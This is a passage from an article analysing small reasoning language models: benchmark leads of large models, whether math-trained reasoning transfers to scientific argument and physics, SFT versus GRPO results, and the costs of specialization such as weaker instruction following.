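| Larger model | Lead on OJBench | Lead on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 21.7 |

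The contrast between reasoning and knowledge therefore comes mostly from tests like AIME, where scores are already so high that large models can't lead by much. Hard programming problems may also require knowledge, such as familiarity with many algorithms, which could explain why small models fall behind on them. But this explanation makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any reasoning test on which small models fall behind could then count as a knowledge test.

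A proper test would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same recipe. If the hypothesis is right, scores on hard reasoning problems should level off at a small size, while scores on factual recall keep rising as models grow. VibeThinker-3B and its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor can't be compared this way because they had different base models and training data.

### Do the skills carry over to other subjects?

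If a small model has learned general procedures for reasoning, they should help outside mathematics and programming. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested models on scientific arguments. In one task, models classified an author's reply to a peer reviewer as agreement, disagreement or neither. OpenAI's o3 classified only 49.5% of the replies correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

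The o3 model was 96% accurate at finding claims in grant abstracts and 86% accurate at telling supporting evidence from contrary evidence, so the researchers go too far in concluding that strong general reasoning doesn't transfer to scientific argument. They also didn't test a small model trained for mathematics, so their results can't show how well VibeThinker-3B would do.

Training on the task itself helped two small models a lot. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B went through SFT on 3,000 short explanations of correct answers, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then GRPO. The 3B model then beat o3 at classifying replies. The 1B model's score rose from 16.0% to 51.5%, but 16% is half of what guessing would score, so part of the gain came from learning to give a usable answer at all.

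When asked to decide whether a sentence supports a claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, the 1-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to always answer "irrelevant" instead of looking for evidence. After reinforcement learning, it reached 99.5% accuracy, but its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was only 33.25%. A model that always answered "irrelevant" would get exactly these scores if 199 of every 200 sentences were irrelevant and the F1 score was an average over the three possible answers.

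Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about transfer in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, although their student, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, is above the small range. They used language models to generate physics problems whose answers a program can check. The student writes its final formula as a Python function, and the program compares the function's output with the correct values, usually for five inputs. They trained one copy of the student with GRPO on the easy problems and another with SFT on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces for the same problems.

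| Test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems, easy | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Generated problems, medium | 26.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| Problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Problems adapted from research papers | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| TPBench, a theoretical physics test | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

SFT did better than GRPO on problems like those in training, but worse on problems written by people. With either method, some of the gain carried over to other physics problems, but much of it did not. GRPO added 14.7 points on the easy generated problems but only about 6 on each of the three outside tests. A developer who looked only at the generated problems would therefore expect far too much improvement on others.

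Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite, that SFT carried over to new tests better than reinforcement learning. The breadth of the SFT data may explain the difference. Their best SFT models were trained on large collections of traces, while the physics student's traces covered one narrow set of problems.

Woodward and colleagues also classified the mistakes in wrong answers to the 20 problems that improved most. After GRPO, factual errors, which included misremembered physics and misread questions, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong answer. Mathematical errors were about as frequent as before. GRPO gave the model no worked solutions to copy, so the training probably helped it make better use of facts it already had. This is another reason not to treat a science score as a simple measure of how many facts a model can store.

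### What specialization can cost

Training for one skill can damage another. MobileLLM-R2's general knowledge declined during its mathematics-heavy mid-training. In the study of scientific argument, reinforcement learning raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy at classifying replies from 19.5% to 51.5%, but its accuracy at classifying evidence fell from 65.0% to 47.0%.

Woodward and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and couldn't get it to improve. They suspect that a small model already optimized this heavily can't specialize further without losing some of its broad reasoning ability. They give no scores for these attempts, so unsuitable training settings could be the cause instead.

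Specialized reasoning models can also be poor at following instructions. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter OpenReasoning-Nemotron scores 80.2% on AIME 2026 but only 44.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting rules. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL scores 76.0% on AIME 2026 and 59.7% on IFEval. Qwen3.5-4B, a more general model, does better on both, with 84.0% and 89.8%.

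VibeThinker-3B avoids this weakness, scoring 93.4% on IFEval. Its last round of reinforcement learning trained it on instructions, which probably helped, but Xu and colleagues give no score from before that round. IFEval covers only explicit rules, such as how many items a list should have. They published no test of open-ended conversation, and their only test of general knowledge was GPQA Diamond. In the model card, they recommend the model for competitive programming and say it isn't meant to replace large models.
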